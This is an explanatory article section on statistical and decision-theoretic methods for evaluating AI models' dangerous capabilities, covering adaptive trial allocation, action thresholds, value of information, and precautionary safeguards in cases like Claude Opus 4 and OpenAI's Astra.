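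### Choosing which item to run next

An evaluator can also reduce the number of trials needed by choosing which benchmark item to test next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) estimates how many items a system passes reliably, for example at least 90% of the time. It models each item's pass rate with a separate Beta distribution. If γ is the current probability that an item's pass rate is below the required rate, that item adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. This is largest when the evaluator is least sure whether the item meets the required rate. The next trial goes to the item for which it should reduce the variance most.

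The method needed 43% to 44% fewer generations than giving every item the same number of trials on two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) and GAIA, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. One run on GAIA passed 17 of 27 questions, but repeated trials showed that the most probable number of questions the agent could pass more than 90% of the time was only six.

The method gained little on JailbreakBench, which tests whether a model refuses 100 harmful requests. The model refused most of them nearly every time, and it takes many trials to confirm that a refusal rate is above 95% instead of just below it. The method therefore ran its trials on mostly the same prompts as an even allocation would. When Kher and colleagues lowered the required rate to 80% or less, a few trials settled most prompts and the saving was 54% to 84%.

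This approach treats the items as fixed, so it helps estimate accuracy on the benchmark but does little to update a prior about a wider class of tasks. The evaluator also has to average the results within each item before averaging across items, because pooling all the trials would give too much weight to the uncertain items, which receive the most trials.

### The probability at which to act

None of these stopping rules determines how sure an evaluator needs to be. That depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a developer must decide whether to add safeguards to a model that may have a dangerous capability. Let q be the probability that it has the capability, C the cost of a false alarm (adding safeguards that the model doesn't need) and M the cost of a miss (leaving them out when it does). The expected cost of a mistake is (1 − q)C with safeguards and qM without them. Adding safeguards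 is cheaper if

q > C/(C + M).

If a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, the threshold is 5%, and above that the developer should treat the model as capable even if it probably isn't.

Take the example in which a dangerous model solves 30% of the tasks and a harmless one 10%, with a 10% prior probability that the model is dangerous. With M = 19C, the developer should add safeguards before running any trials, because 10% is above 5%. Two failures lower the probability to 6.3%, and a third lowers it to 4.97%, just below the threshold. The number of failures needed grows slowly as the stakes rise:

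| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability at which to act | Failures in a row needed to go below it, from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 times | 5% | 3 |
| 99 times | 1% | 10 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 19 |

These counts assume that the setup doesn't hide the capability. If there is a 20% chance that it does, no number of failed trials can lower the probability that the model has the capability from 10% to less than 2.2%. A developer whose threshold for removing safeguards is 1% therefore can't reach it by running more trials in the same setup.

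Developers usually have more than two options. Suppose a lighter safeguard, such as closer monitoring, costs 0.2C if the model is harmless and halves the harm if it is dangerous. With M = 19C, the lighter safeguard has the lowest expected cost when the probability that the model is dangerous is between about 2% and 8%. After three failures, the developer should therefore switch to the lighter safeguard instead of removing protection.

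### What another trial is worth

A trial can affect the outcome only by changing what the developer does. Further testing is worthwhile only if it costs less than the expected saving from better decisions, which decision theorists call the *value of information*.

With a 10% prior and M = 19C, the developer starts by adding safeguards, at an expected cost of 0.9C. A single trial has no value, because a failure would lower the probability only to 8%, and the developer would still keep the safeguards. Three trials have almost no value, because if all three fail, the probability is so close to 5% that keeping the safeguards and dropping them have almost the same expected cost.

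It would still be a mistake to stop there, because a larger batch can be very valuable:

| Independent trials | Omit safeguards if successes are at most | Expected cost of a mistake | Saving from testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | never | 0.90C | none |
| 3 | 0 | 0.896C | 0.004C |
| 10 | 1 | 0.52C | 0.38C |
| 20 | 3 | 0.32C | 0.58C |
| 30 | 5 | 0.21C | 0.69C |
| 40 | 6 | 0.13C | 0.77C |

The third group of ten trials saves about 0.11C and the fourth about 0.08C. If ten trials cost 0.1C, the developer should run 30 and stop. An evaluator who considered only the next trial would never start testing. Stopping early when the results are lopsided would do better than any of these fixed plans.

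Repeating one expensive task may also be a poor use of money. If repeats have a correlation of 1/3, any number of attempts at one simulated network provides at most as much information as three independent trials for a decision about networks in general. In this example, three independent trials would save less than 1% of the cost of a false alarm.

### Scores close to a safety threshold

Many developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues argue that comparing a single score with a cut-off is a poor way to apply these thresholds. In their example, the limit is 25% correct answers on a benchmark. A model that scores 75% is clearly over the limit, but few people would call a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky.

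With 1,000 independent questions and a uniform prior, a score of 24.9% gives a 48% probability that the true rate is above 25%, and a score of 25.1% gives 54%. A developer who follows the 5% rule would add safeguards in both cases. The score at which safeguards become necessary then depends on the size of the test:

| Independent trials | Lowest score that leaves more than a 5% chance of a true rate above 25% |
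| --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% (one success) |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 22.8% |

A small test therefore makes safeguards more likely, and a developer who wants to avoid them has a reason to test more. If the developer compares only the score with the cut-off, a small test gives a dangerous model a good chance of passing by luck. With ten trials and a cut-off of 25%, a model with a true rate of 30% scores below the cut-off about 38% of the time.

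### Safeguards without conclusive results

Developers have acted before testing settled whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which make it harder to steal the model or use it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, as it had for earlier models, but it had not determined that the model had crossed it. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of High, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

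OpenAI applied similar reasoning to cyberattack capability. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that OpenAI had paused the model because it had triggered safety protocols.

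On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated that it met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, the model can find and develop exploits for unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and had planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first, then expand access for defenders.

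In the Astra case, the precaution came 27 days before the firm conclusion. AISI's later result on Zero Energy, 11 successes in 11 completed runs, suggests the concern was reasonable. But one case can't show how often such precautions are right. Irregular also found that the model didn't succeed against any fully hardened target, which makes the evidence less one-sided.

If missing a dangerous capability would be far worse than a false alarm, a developer who can't rule the capability out has good reason to add safeguards. The developer can remove them later if further tests are reassuring, but can't undo an attack. Adding them early also gives evaluators time to run more informative tests without leaving the public exposed.

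Critics can object that this lets the prior determine the decision. With M = 19C, a developer with a prior of 4% would release the model without safeguards, while one with a prior of 10% would add them, and neither would run any tests first. A developer could also choose the prior that leads to the cheaper or more convenient answer. False alarms can also do harm. Restrictions on cybersecurity work, for example, can keep a useful tool from people who are trying to fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

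The objection is strongest when trials are few or uninformative. If the trials are sound, resolving even a large disagreement takes fairly few of them. In the 30%-against-10% example, an evaluator who starts at 10% needs three straight failures to go below 5%, and one who starts at 50% needs 12. But if the setup may be hiding the capability, failures may never bring the evaluator who starts at 50% below the threshold. The safeguards would then stay in place because of that evaluator's prior until someone improves the elicitation.

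A developer can make precaution easier to challenge by publishing, before testing, its prior, how serious it assumes each mistake would be, and what result would lead it to remove the safeguards. If no feasible result would, the developer should say that its decision depends on the prior and the assumed seriousness of each mistake, so that outsiders can dispute those directly.
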